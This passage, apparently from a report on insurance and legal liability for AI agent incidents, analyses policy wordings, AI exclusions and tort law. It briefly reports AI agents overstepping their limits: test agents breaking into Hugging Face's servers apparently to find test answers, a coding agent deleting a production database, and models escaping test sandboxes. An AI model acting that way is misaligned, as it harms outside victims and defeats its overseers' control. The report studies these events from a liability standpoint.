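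The rental companies are PocketOS's customers, so their claims would fit errors-and-omissions cover better than cyber cover. Tokio Marine HCC's cyber form excludes customers' claims over professional services. An exception for broken promises to protect private information might cover the deleted records, but probably not a day of lost rentals.

Even a covered lawsuit can leave the lab with a large bill. The non-profit suing OpenAI wants a court order, not damages. Tokio Marine HCC treats a demand for such an order as a claim, so it could cover OpenAI's legal fees if the other conditions were met, but it excludes the cost of obeying the order. If a court told OpenAI to improve its containment, OpenAI would have to pay for that work itself.

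These gaps leave a lab more exposed than its victim, which gives the lab an incentive to contain its agents. That incentive is limited by the strength of the legal claims victims can bring.

### Intent

Few of the important triggers require intent, and the main exception is cyber-terrorism. Tokio Marine HCC's definition requires disruptive activities that are intended to intimidate and are also either "intended to cause harm" or intended to further political or similar aims. Chubb's (2019) requires an act by "an individual or any group of individuals". Neither definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's agents were apparently looking for test answers and no person had told them to attack. Hugging Face would not need either definition to apply, because unauthorised access is a separate trigger.

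The requirement that a failure be unintentional could cause more trouble for a deployer. Beazley's policy wording says a system failure must be "unintentional", and an insurer might argue that PocketOS's agent deleted the database on purpose. That argument confuses the agent with the policyholder, PocketOS, which did not intend the outage. An insurer that relied on the agent's intent would also have to explain why it covers an employer for sabotage by a human employee.

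### Safeguards switched off on purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to test models without some of their usual safeguards. Whether a misconduct exclusion would apply depends on its wording. The Oregon form excludes criminal, dishonest, fraudulent or malicious acts and knowing violations of the law. On its face, removing a filter to measure what a model can do is none of these. Clyde & Co wrote in July that the incident raised questions under American computer-crime law, but that it was too early to say whether anyone had broken that law.

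Tokio Marine HCC's exclusion is wider because it also lists any "willful, intentional, deliberate" act by an insured. Taken literally, that would include switching off a filter, but also nearly every business decision that led to a claim. The exclusion's title refers to "Dishonest or Intentional Conduct", and a court would probably look for intended harm or wrongdoing. The insurer may pay for the defence until a final ruling or the policyholder's admission establishes the conduct, and can then recover the money.

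A lab's prior knowledge may be a bigger threat to its cover. Tokio Marine HCC excludes claims arising from circumstances that an executive knew about, or should have known about, before a date set in the policy. If OpenAI had taken out a policy on 1 July with that day as the cut-off, its insurer would ask whether the warnings of May and June had reached an executive. This kind of exclusion gives executives a reason to act on warnings before they buy cover. It may also encourage them to avoid hearing about warnings, although the words "should have been aware" limit that.

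Policy conditions can discourage openness too. Coalition and Tokio Marine HCC both forbid policyholders to admit liability without the insurer's consent. Tokio Marine HCC allows prompt public acknowledgement of a breach where the law requires it, if the policyholder tells the insurer as soon as it reasonably can. A lab that voluntarily discloses that an attacking agent was its own has less protection. It could argue that it admitted a fact, not liability, but its lawyers may still advise it to wait, and the victim would then spend longer looking for the attacker.

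### When the attacker might be a state

For several days Hugging Face did not know who had broken in. If the intruder had been a foreign government, an exclusion for state attacks could have applied.

Tokio Marine HCC and the Oregon form both use narrow exclusions for state-backed attacks. They exclude an attack only if a sovereign state carried it out, directed it or controlled it, and the attack was part of a war or did major damage to a country's essential services, security or defence. Tokio Marine HCC also excludes state-backed attacks that are part of immediate preparations for war. The exclusion for major damage does not apply to the policyholder's computers outside the affected country. The Hugging Face intrusion did not come close to causing major damage to a country, so the exclusion would probably not have applied even if a government had been responsible.

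Uncertainty about the attacker should therefore matter only in a much larger incident. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so an unknown attacker favours the policyholder, though the insurer might delay payment while it investigates. Agents make the attacker harder to identify because they can work through other people's machines, as OpenAI's did through Modal's. A government could also lose control of its own agent. It would then be debatable whether the agent's attacks were still "by" the state, since nobody in the government would have chosen the target.

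### What insurers have said and changed

MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies by late August 2026, Claims Journal reported. Ryan Kratz, MSIG's head of cyber for North America, said insurers would need to keep reviewing it as AI became able to find flaws and attack on its own. A Beazley spokesperson said customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that the company was developing new cover.

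Beazley announced a "clarifying endorsement" on 18 September that explains how its existing cover applies to AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that the wording appears in Beazley's cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies. As described, the endorsement would reassure an attack victim like Hugging Face more than a deployer like PocketOS, which nobody had attacked.

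Coalition's older endorsement has the same weakness. It adds an AI security event to the policy, and Insurtech Insights describes that event as a computer security failure caused by AI. The endorsement makes clear that AI can cause a security failure, but it does not help a company whose own agent did the damage while its security worked as designed.

QBE thinks its existing cover deals with most cases. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, told reporters that losses remain covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said underwriters think it is important to keep covering such events. Insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. This fits the existing policy forms, because most of their triggers describe what happened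 to a computer, not who or what did it.

Their reassurances are only partial. Life Insurance International had earlier reported that QBE and Beazley were among the insurers drafting tighter limits for some AI-related claims, including a lower QBE limit for criminals' misuse of a company's language models. In its statement, QBE also assumes that the agent has caused a "conventional" incident, which is in dispute when an agent stays within its permissions. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may class an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed.

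Others in the industry are less confident in the old wording. An industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies not designed for autonomous systems. In September the insurer AXA XL published four AI loss scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton notes that AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for each. None specifically describes an agent attacking a stranger or deleting its owner's data.

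A deployer can settle some of the doubt before a loss by asking its insurer to confirm in writing that "system failure" includes damage by the deployer's own agent and that the policy covers data held in the cloud. A lab needs confirmation that its liability cover applies when its agent breaches a computer the lab does not own.

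## AI exclusions, silent cover and affirmative cover

A silent policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so the insurer and policyholder argue after a loss about what it covers. An affirmative policy expressly covers AI losses, and an exclusion removes them from cover. Silent cover becomes affirmative when the insurer confirms in writing that the policy covers damage caused by the policyholder's own agent. One company can have all three at once, because each of its policies may treat AI differently.

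Insurers faced a similar problem with cyber risk. In 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread around the world, and some victims claimed under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. The industry called this exposure "silent cyber". Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required that by 2020 property reinsurance contracts either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*).

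AI losses are harder to classify because, as Leung and colleagues point out, AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool behind it, the product that failed or only part of the background. At PocketOS, the agent sent the command that deleted the database, but an access key with excessive permissions and a missing confirmation step also contributed. An insurer could describe that loss in several ways, and each might place it under a different policy.

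### General liability exclusions

The best-known AI exclusions apply to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that much of the American industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions, whose full wording appears in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025):

- **CG 40 47** amends the commercial general liability policy. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes claims such as defamation.
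- **CG 40 48** amends the same policy but removes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** amends separate cover for products and completed work. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. The agents in all four incidents ran on language models that produce text and code, so they probably fit this definition, although it does not mention autonomy or actions.

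The phrase "arising out of" in the CG 40 47 exclusion is a loose causal test. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose an agent sets a warehouse's refrigeration temperature too high, a faulty alarm fails to warn anyone, and a customer's food spoils. The insurer could refuse to cover the customer's claim even though the faulty alarm also contributed to the damage.

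These forms hardly affect cover for a typical agent cyber incident, because they do not amend cyber policies and general liability policies seldom pay for lost data or a break-in. Hugging Face's rebuilt servers and PocketOS's 30 hours of disruption involved no injury and probably no property damage as insurers define it. The main exception is privacy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that claims over biometric data may trigger general liability cover, so CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could matter if an agent published personal information.

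According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk said the new forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". PropertyCasualty360 reports that ISO never intended general liability policies to cover generative AI, but that attaching the forms will usually reduce cover. A policyholder whose policy is silent on AI could cite that reduction to argue that the policy still covers it.

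Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the three exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A filing only gives an insurer the option to use the exclusions, and there seems to be no public count of the policies that contain them.

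### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader form, PC 51380. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes it as intended for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary liability policies. Fiduciary policies cover claims over the management of employee benefit plans.

A specimen that Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed to members of the Lloyd's Market Association closely matches the published descriptions of Berkley's form. It removes losses from claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI. It then lists examples, several of which bear on agents:

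- Claims that the policyholder breached a duty concerning the deployment or "containment" of AI.
- Claims that its AI policies, procedures or training were inadequate.
- Claims over any product or service that incorporates AI.
- Claims over promises that a chatbot made.
- Demands that the company investigate, monitor or contain AI risks.

The specimen applies only to claims against the policyholder, so it would not stop a victim from recovering its own forensic bills or lost income under a cyber policy. It could still leave a company without liability cover for a cyber incident caused by an AI agent, because claims over failed technology services often fall under errors-and-omissions policies.

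If PocketOS's errors-and-omissions policy used Berkley's wording, for example, the company could recover its own lost income from its cyber insurer but have no cover for lawsuits by its car-rental customers.

The exclusion also applies to companies that had no part in the agent's behaviour, because the specimen wording excludes the use of AI "by any person or entity". If Hugging Face's users sued it for failing to keep OpenAI's agents out, an insurer with this wording could refuse the claim. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a different exclusion from an actual policy. It excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, which is a very loose link, but only where the insured used the AI. Hugging Face would therefore have a better chance of cover with that wording.

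The clause on demands in a Berkley-style exclusion could remove any cover that OpenAI's directors-and-officers policy would otherwise provide for the legal cost of responding to the state attorneys general who told it to stop its tests.

An absolute exclusion applies however well a company contains its agents. A deployer that gives its agent narrow permissions loses the same cover as one that gives its agent an administrator's password. Both still have a reason to prevent losses they would have to pay for themselves, but neither gets a lower premium or wider cover for doing so.

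Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley filing that applies to several lines, including general liability, and filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia. The full text of the other insurers' forms is not always public, so their scope is hard to judge. Architects' and engineers' professional policies also contain exclusions for AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* reports that insurers are considering extending Berkley's approach to other lines.

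### Exclusions and sub-limits in cyber policies

Cyber policies have changed less, and most cyber insurers have so far been clarifying their existing cover. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks for now. The software blog TianPan.co (2026) describes a "coverage vacuum" for companies that use agents and predicts that insurers will exclude the exposure. That may fit some professional and management liability policies.

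Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions said in a Reuters report (republished by Carrier Management, 2026) that one possibility is to exclude events in which a single model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Another is to exclude losses caused when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. No insurer appears to have published a cyber exclusion specifically for autonomous action.

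Insurers can also restrict cover with a sub-limit, a lower maximum payout for one kind of loss within a larger policy. Life Insurance International reports that QBE's wording would cap payment for LLMjacking, in which criminals break into a company's language models to use them without paying, at about $250,000 on a $5 million policy. Brokers said QBE's and Beazley's sub-limits limited payments for specified AI losses to roughly 10% of the policy's value. Beazley's wording, which concerned breaches of regulations, was still a draft.

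Neither sub-limit applies to damage an agent causes on its own, though brokers and lawyers worried that insurers might extend the approach to other AI losses. On a $2 million loss under a policy with a $50,000 retention and a $5 million limit, the insurer would normally pay $1.95 million. Infosecurity Magazine gives $500,000 as an example of a sub-limit on a $5 million programme. If that sub-limit applied, the policyholder would bear $1.5 million of the loss. Affirmative cover with a sub-limit can therefore be worth less than silent cover without one.

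Changes to ordinary definitions are harder to spot. Fenwick warns of "quiet" erosion, in which an insurer narrows a definition or an insuring agreement without adding an exclusion that has AI in its title. For example, an insurer could redefine "system failure" to leave out actions taken with valid credentials. PocketOS would then lose its best argument for cover, even though the policy still did not mention AI.

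### Wording about autonomous action

Agents mostly fall under these exclusions because the definitions of AI are broad. Hopkins's specimen definition closely follows the EU AI Act's but leaves out the Act's reference to systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It covers any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, including decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Deleting a database fits that description more easily than it fits ISO's "content or responses".

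Many systems that nobody would call an agent, such as a spam filter or a credit-scoring model, also meet such a definition. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* asks whether a policyholder can know which of its systems meet it, and whether the insurer knows.

*Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents*, by the risk-modelling company Kovrr, reports that underwriters think the new affirmative endorsements suit chatbots better than autonomous agents. It advises companies to describe their agents in detail when they apply for cover. Hopkins suggests that insurers use application forms to ask who checks an AI system's output and how the company protects the system from attack. The suggested questions don't cover what the system can change or delete, which an insurer would most need to know about an agent like the one at PocketOS.

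### A survey of 26 products and exclusions

Leung and colleagues built a grid of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items. The threats ranged from data poisoning to rogue agents and came mainly from catalogues published by security organisations. The insurance items were 14 AI products and endorsements, six older lines such as standard cyber insurance, and six groups of exclusions.

This produced 1,430 cells. Three people independently coded each cell as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, using the same evidence. Language models helped them find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions. When the three disagreed, they discussed the cell, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

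In 969 cells, about two-thirds of the total, the coders found no public position. The other 461 divided as follows:

| Position | Cells | Share of stated positions |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues treat their affirmative share of about half as an upper bound, because the coders counted a cell as affirmative if a product page named the threat, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat a claim. The share therefore does not show that insurers pay for about half of AI threats. The researchers had no claims data to check it against, because no detailed loss figures have been published for any of the AI products, and Armilla and AIUC, two of the main specialists, had been selling cover for less than two years.

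The choice of products also affects the result. More than half of the 26 items were in the grid because they advertise AI cover. AIUC's policy and Coalition's AI endorsement together account for 85 of the 243 affirmative cells. Every cell counts equally, however many policies the insurer has sold.

The grid probably understates some exclusions. The coders marked the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's PC 51380, because they counted only what the published ISO wording directly captures. They acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

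The row for rogue agents is the most relevant to agent cyber incidents. Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Coalition and Apollo affirmatively cover this threat, both Berkley filings exclude it, and technology errors-and-omissions cover is silent. Standard cyber policies have no stated position on rogue agents, but they affirmatively cover "tool misuse", where an agent uses its access in a harmful way. The deletion at PocketOS could belong in either row, so the grid does not show whether a standard cyber policy would cover it.

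A follow-up by four of the same researchers compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. The threats insurers publicly claimed to cover bore little relation to what had happened. Insurers claimed that seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the researchers found no recorded incidents of it. Insurers claimed that three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

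### Products that name agent losses

The table gives the limits that Leung and colleagues list and shows which products they coded as affirmative for rogue agents.

| Product | Main focus | Limit | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC AI Liability | False output, infringement and data leakage by agents | $50 million | Affirmative |
| Armilla AI Liability | Model errors and agent failures | $25 million | Affirmative |
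| Testudo AI Liability | AI liability of mid-sized companies | None listed | Affirmative |
| Coalition AI endorsement | AI-related cyber events | None listed | Affirmative |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | None listed | Affirmative |
| AXA XL generative AI endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement and regulatory claims, among others | None listed | No position |
| Munich Re aiSure | Failure of a model to perform as guaranteed | None listed | No position |

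Armilla and AIUC come closest to filling the gap left by cyber policies that are silent on AI. In a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management, Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said that some agent losses will "absolutely" fall within cyber policies. He said the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla sells a product for those cases, so he has an interest in raising them, but the policy forms support his point.

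Both companies sell liability insurance, which would help PocketOS if its rental customers sued but would not replace its own lost income. The public descriptions leave unclear whether "agent failure" includes an agent breaking into the network of someone who never bought or used it, which is the important question for a lab. AIUC also ties its cover to an audit of the customer's agent.

Coalition has included its AI endorsement in its base cyber policy since 2025, so customers get the cover without having to know about the risk and ask for it. Apollo's best-known recent deal in this field is a programme for Uber's self-driving vehicles, which suggests physical accidents are an important part of its business.

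Munich Re's aiSure backs a company's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform to a certain standard. OpenAI's agents might well have met such a standard, because they were working to complete their task, but they caused harm by breaking into other people's systems along the way.

Standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A $50 million limit would cover the known costs of any of the four incidents, but some ordinary breaches cost more. Blackbaud paid about $59 million to American regulators alone.

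### What cover the labs hold

Most of what is known about the labs' insurance comes from an October 2025 *Financial Times* report. People familiar with OpenAI's policy said the company had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that another person put the figure much lower, and that everyone agreed the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar legal claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

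OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits, perhaps through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure its own risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* reports that Anthropic was using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Both labs also had traditional business insurance, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*.

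These reports were mostly about lawsuits over copyright and similar harms, and they predate the 2026 intrusions by months. They do not show whether OpenAI's policies cover an agent that breaks into another company. If the policies do, the reported maximum was probably enough for an incident on the scale of Hugging Face's, since it would cover even the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested.

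A lab keeps the full financial benefit of preventing losses it would have to pay itself, so having little insurance gives it a stronger reason to contain its agents. This applies only to losses that victims can make it pay. A captive insurer, which the lab owns, affects the timing of payments more than the incentive, because the money still comes from the lab or its investors.

### The arguments over exclusions

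The main argument for exclusions is that silent cover hides a risk nobody has priced. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk cannot charge careless deployers more for it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most agent risk now sits in existing policies as silent cover. They cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that some insurers are too optimistic.

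Darryl Smith, a partner at Clyde & Co, similarly says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the ISO forms help insurers define, price and manage AI risks. The history of cyber insurance offers some support, since insurers removed cyber losses from general policies and then built a separate market for them. National Law Review credits AI exclusions with prompting new products such as Armilla's.

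Trout and colleagues accept that AI exclusions may be necessary but warn that they leave businesses without cover when they most need it. Fenwick adds that insurers are narrowing each line of insurance separately, so exclusions can overlap until no policy covers the loss. Whether a company has cover may then depend on how the plaintiff words the complaint. An outside victim also loses out if the deployer can't afford to pay without insurance.

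Critics can also object that insurers don't learn from the incidents they exclude. An insurer that pays for an agent incident has a reason to find out which permission or network control failed, and it can ask its other customers to fix the same weakness. If it excludes the loss, it may never see the evidence. Econofact notes that insurers already lack reliable data on AI incidents.

More claims would only partly solve that problem. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so past losses quickly become a poor guide to future ones. They recommend that insurers also test agents' performance before setting a price. But a claim can still show why a particular safeguard failed, and that information may stay useful for longer than loss statistics.

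Trout and his co-authors recommend ending silent cover by a set date, as Lloyd's did for cyber, and replacing it with clear affirmative cover. They also recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream models for now. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain customers from such a change, and several of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They believe AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but today's largest standalone policies have limits far below that.

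The replacement wording matters as much as the deadline. Morgan Lewis suggests that policies may need to separate the technology from the resulting harm. Under that approach, Hugging Face's cover for a break-in would not depend on whether a person or an agent carried it out. An insurer could then deal separately with losses caused by the policyholder's own agents, and charge more for an agent that can delete a live database without anyone's approval.

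## What labs, deployers and hosts owe an outside victim under present law

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it matters to a lab only if the people its agents harm can sue successfully. No court appears to have decided such a claim. A victim who has no contract with the defendant can try to base a claim on negligence, product liability, vicarious liability (responsibility for someone else's wrong) or a computer-misuse statute.

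### Negligence

Three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the lawyer Zick argued in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) that negligence fit the case better than anti-hacking law. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and run capable models in an environment that failed to contain them.

The deployer's duty of care is the easiest element of negligence for a victim to prove. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A company that gives an agent passwords and tasks is managing its own property, and it puts at risk anyone whose systems the agent can reach.

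A lab that only supplies the model is further from the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, addressed its position in July 2026 in Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but judges may find it persuasive. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it concludes that careless users and developers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable, while developers of general-purpose models will mostly escape liability for uses they could not foresee. On that reasoning, Anthropic is more exposed to liability for its own security tests, where it was also the deployer, than for the deletion at PocketOS, where another company built the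 coding agent and PocketOS left it a powerful access key.

Hosts' obligations vary more. American courts rarely require a company to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Modal, which rented out the servers that OpenAI's agents used as a base, could rely on that rule because its customer had left the application open and Modal apparently didn't know about the attack.

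A company that supplies a faulty sandbox is in a weaker position because its own work creates the danger. Irregular supplied the environment from which Claude reached three organisations. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access during a test. If Irregular did make that mistake, the victim of Meta's model could argue that a specialist in test environments should have checked the connection. Irregular could reply that the labs ran the tests and should have checked too. A court can divide the damages between Irregular and the lab.

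A victim can often prove causation without explaining why the model acted as it did. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the database with a narrower access key. Causation is harder to prove if the victim blames the model's training, because the victim must then show how a differently trained model would have behaved. Freshfields notes that opacity can make this difficult. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already handle claims without knowing for certain how a patient would have done under better treatment.

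An agent's own decision could in principle break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, as a criminal's decision usually does. The UK statement compares a developer whose product a criminal misuses to a knife manufacturer, who is generally not liable for a stabbing. But it says a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an agent's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

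Liability therefore depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, and each published incident makes similar harm easier to foresee. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to plead ignorance. This gives labs and deployers a growing reason to contain their agents, at least against the kinds of escape that have already happened.

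### Purely financial losses

In American negligence law, the economic loss rule generally prevents a victim from recovering financial losses unless they result from injury to the victim's own person or property. English law has a similar rule.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak at a gas storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The court refused the businesses' claims for lost income because the leak had not damaged their property. It worried that one accident could otherwise create claims with no clear limit.

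PocketOS's rental customers would face the same difficulty if they sued Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. They lost the use of a booking service for 30 hours. The deleted records were in PocketOS's database, and whether a customer owns such records depends on its contract. Unless they can show damage to their own property or a special relationship with the defendant, they can probably bring only a contract claim against PocketOS.

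Hugging Face has a better argument because the agents changed its own servers. OpenAI could argue that the hardware still works and that the cost of cleaning software is a financial loss. American courts have disagreed about whether data and software count as property for this purpose. Hugging Face probably has a stronger claim for its rebuilding costs than for lost business, because replacing a compromised server's contents looks more like repairing damage than losing trade.

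The rule weakens labs' and deployers' incentive to contain agents where an outage would spread furthest. If an agent disables a service that thousands of companies rely on, the lab or deployer may have to pay for repairing the service but not for its users' much larger losses.

### Product liability

A victim bringing a product liability claim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show a defect in what the defendant sold. These claims are mainly against labs and the companies that build agents on their models, because a deployer usually sells no AI product and a host that rents out servers sells a service.

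The standard of liability depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, courts are likely to ask whether a safer design was feasible, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. This test resembles negligence. The firm says a plaintiff might allege, for example, that guardrails were weak or that high-stakes actions didn't require human approval. A victim might also allege that the developer failed to warn deployers that its agent could enter other people's systems.

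Herbosch thinks AI agents mostly fit existing tort law, which needs only targeted changes. He proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to argue that a safer design was possible. But a lab could reply that the model's behavior resulted from its training, and that the training was a design choice.

An American product claim by Hugging Face has a more basic problem, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them, and one of the models involved was an unreleased research model. The economic loss rule also applies to product claims. Freshfields reports that in England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI mainly when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

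### The revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further because it expressly treats software as a product. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products it covers. Yet the directive gives Hugging Face no claim, because Article 5 grants compensation only to natural persons (human beings). An insurer can sue under the directive only after taking over a natural person's claim.

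Article 6 also limits the losses covered to death, personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". Damage to Hugging Face's production servers or PocketOS's database would not be covered even if a company could sue.

The final wording on data is narrower than the European Commission's original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces. The proposal excluded only data used "exclusively" for professional purposes. The final rule on property still includes that word, but the rule on data does not. If an agent ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses both for work and at home, the laptop is covered, but files she uses for both probably are not. The rule on data also leaves out copying, because an agent that downloads private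 files neither destroys nor corrupts them.

The directive also excludes existing products. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products first sold, supplied or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A lab that tests an unreleased model entirely outside the EU has a defence under Article 11, because it has neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service there.

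For individuals, the directive makes claims easier in several ways:

- A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses.
- A court must presume a defect or causation, subject to rebuttal, if proof is excessively difficult, technical complexity being the main example, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.
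- A contract cannot exclude or limit what a business owes the injured person.
- The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A slow attribution therefore does not use up the victim's time, although a ten-year limit also applies.

The main defendant would be the lab or whoever built the agent. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A cloud host could be liable if the maker has integrated the host's service into the product as a component and a defect in that service makes the product defective. A host that only rents out servers would be harder to hold liable. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

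A lab can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A lab whose agent broke out of a test early on might have been able to prove this. After the disclosures of 2026, a lab will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known such a breakout was possible.

Companies keep whatever rights national law gives them, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would normally have to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that proof easier, with disclosure orders and a presumption of causation that companies could have used too. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

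### Vicarious liability

Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The victim must show a relationship such as employment, a wrong by the employee and a close enough link between the wrong and the job.

There is a case for comparing an AI agent to an employee. Employers often pay when employees do their jobs in forbidden ways, and OpenAI's agents were working on their assigned task by means OpenAI had not approved. If a court accepted the comparison, the deployer would owe damages even if its containment was good. A lab that had only trained the model would be more like the employee's former school, and a host more like the employer's landlord, neither of which usually pays for an employee's wrongs.

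Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that, in English law, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI's own actions because the AI is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. A company may also be liable without being at fault if it owes a duty that it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. OpenAI had no relationship of that kind with Hugging Face.

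American agency law has the same problem. Frankfurt Kurnit cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of AI screening tools, as the "agent" of the employers that used them. But the alleged agent in that case was Workday itself, a company with legal personality and assets, rather than its software. Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The airline had presented the chatbot to customers as a source of information, whereas nobody at Hugging Face relied on anything OpenAI's agents told them.

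A company can also become responsible by ratification, which means knowingly accepting the benefits of an act it had not authorised. Ratification would be difficult to show against OpenAI, which disclosed the break-in and investigated it. It would be easier to show against a lab that kept stolen data and used it.

### Computer-misuse statutes

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. A company bringing the most common claim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. Loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems, so Hugging Face would easily pass $5,000. It would have more difficulty establishing who accessed the computers and whether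 they did so intentionally.

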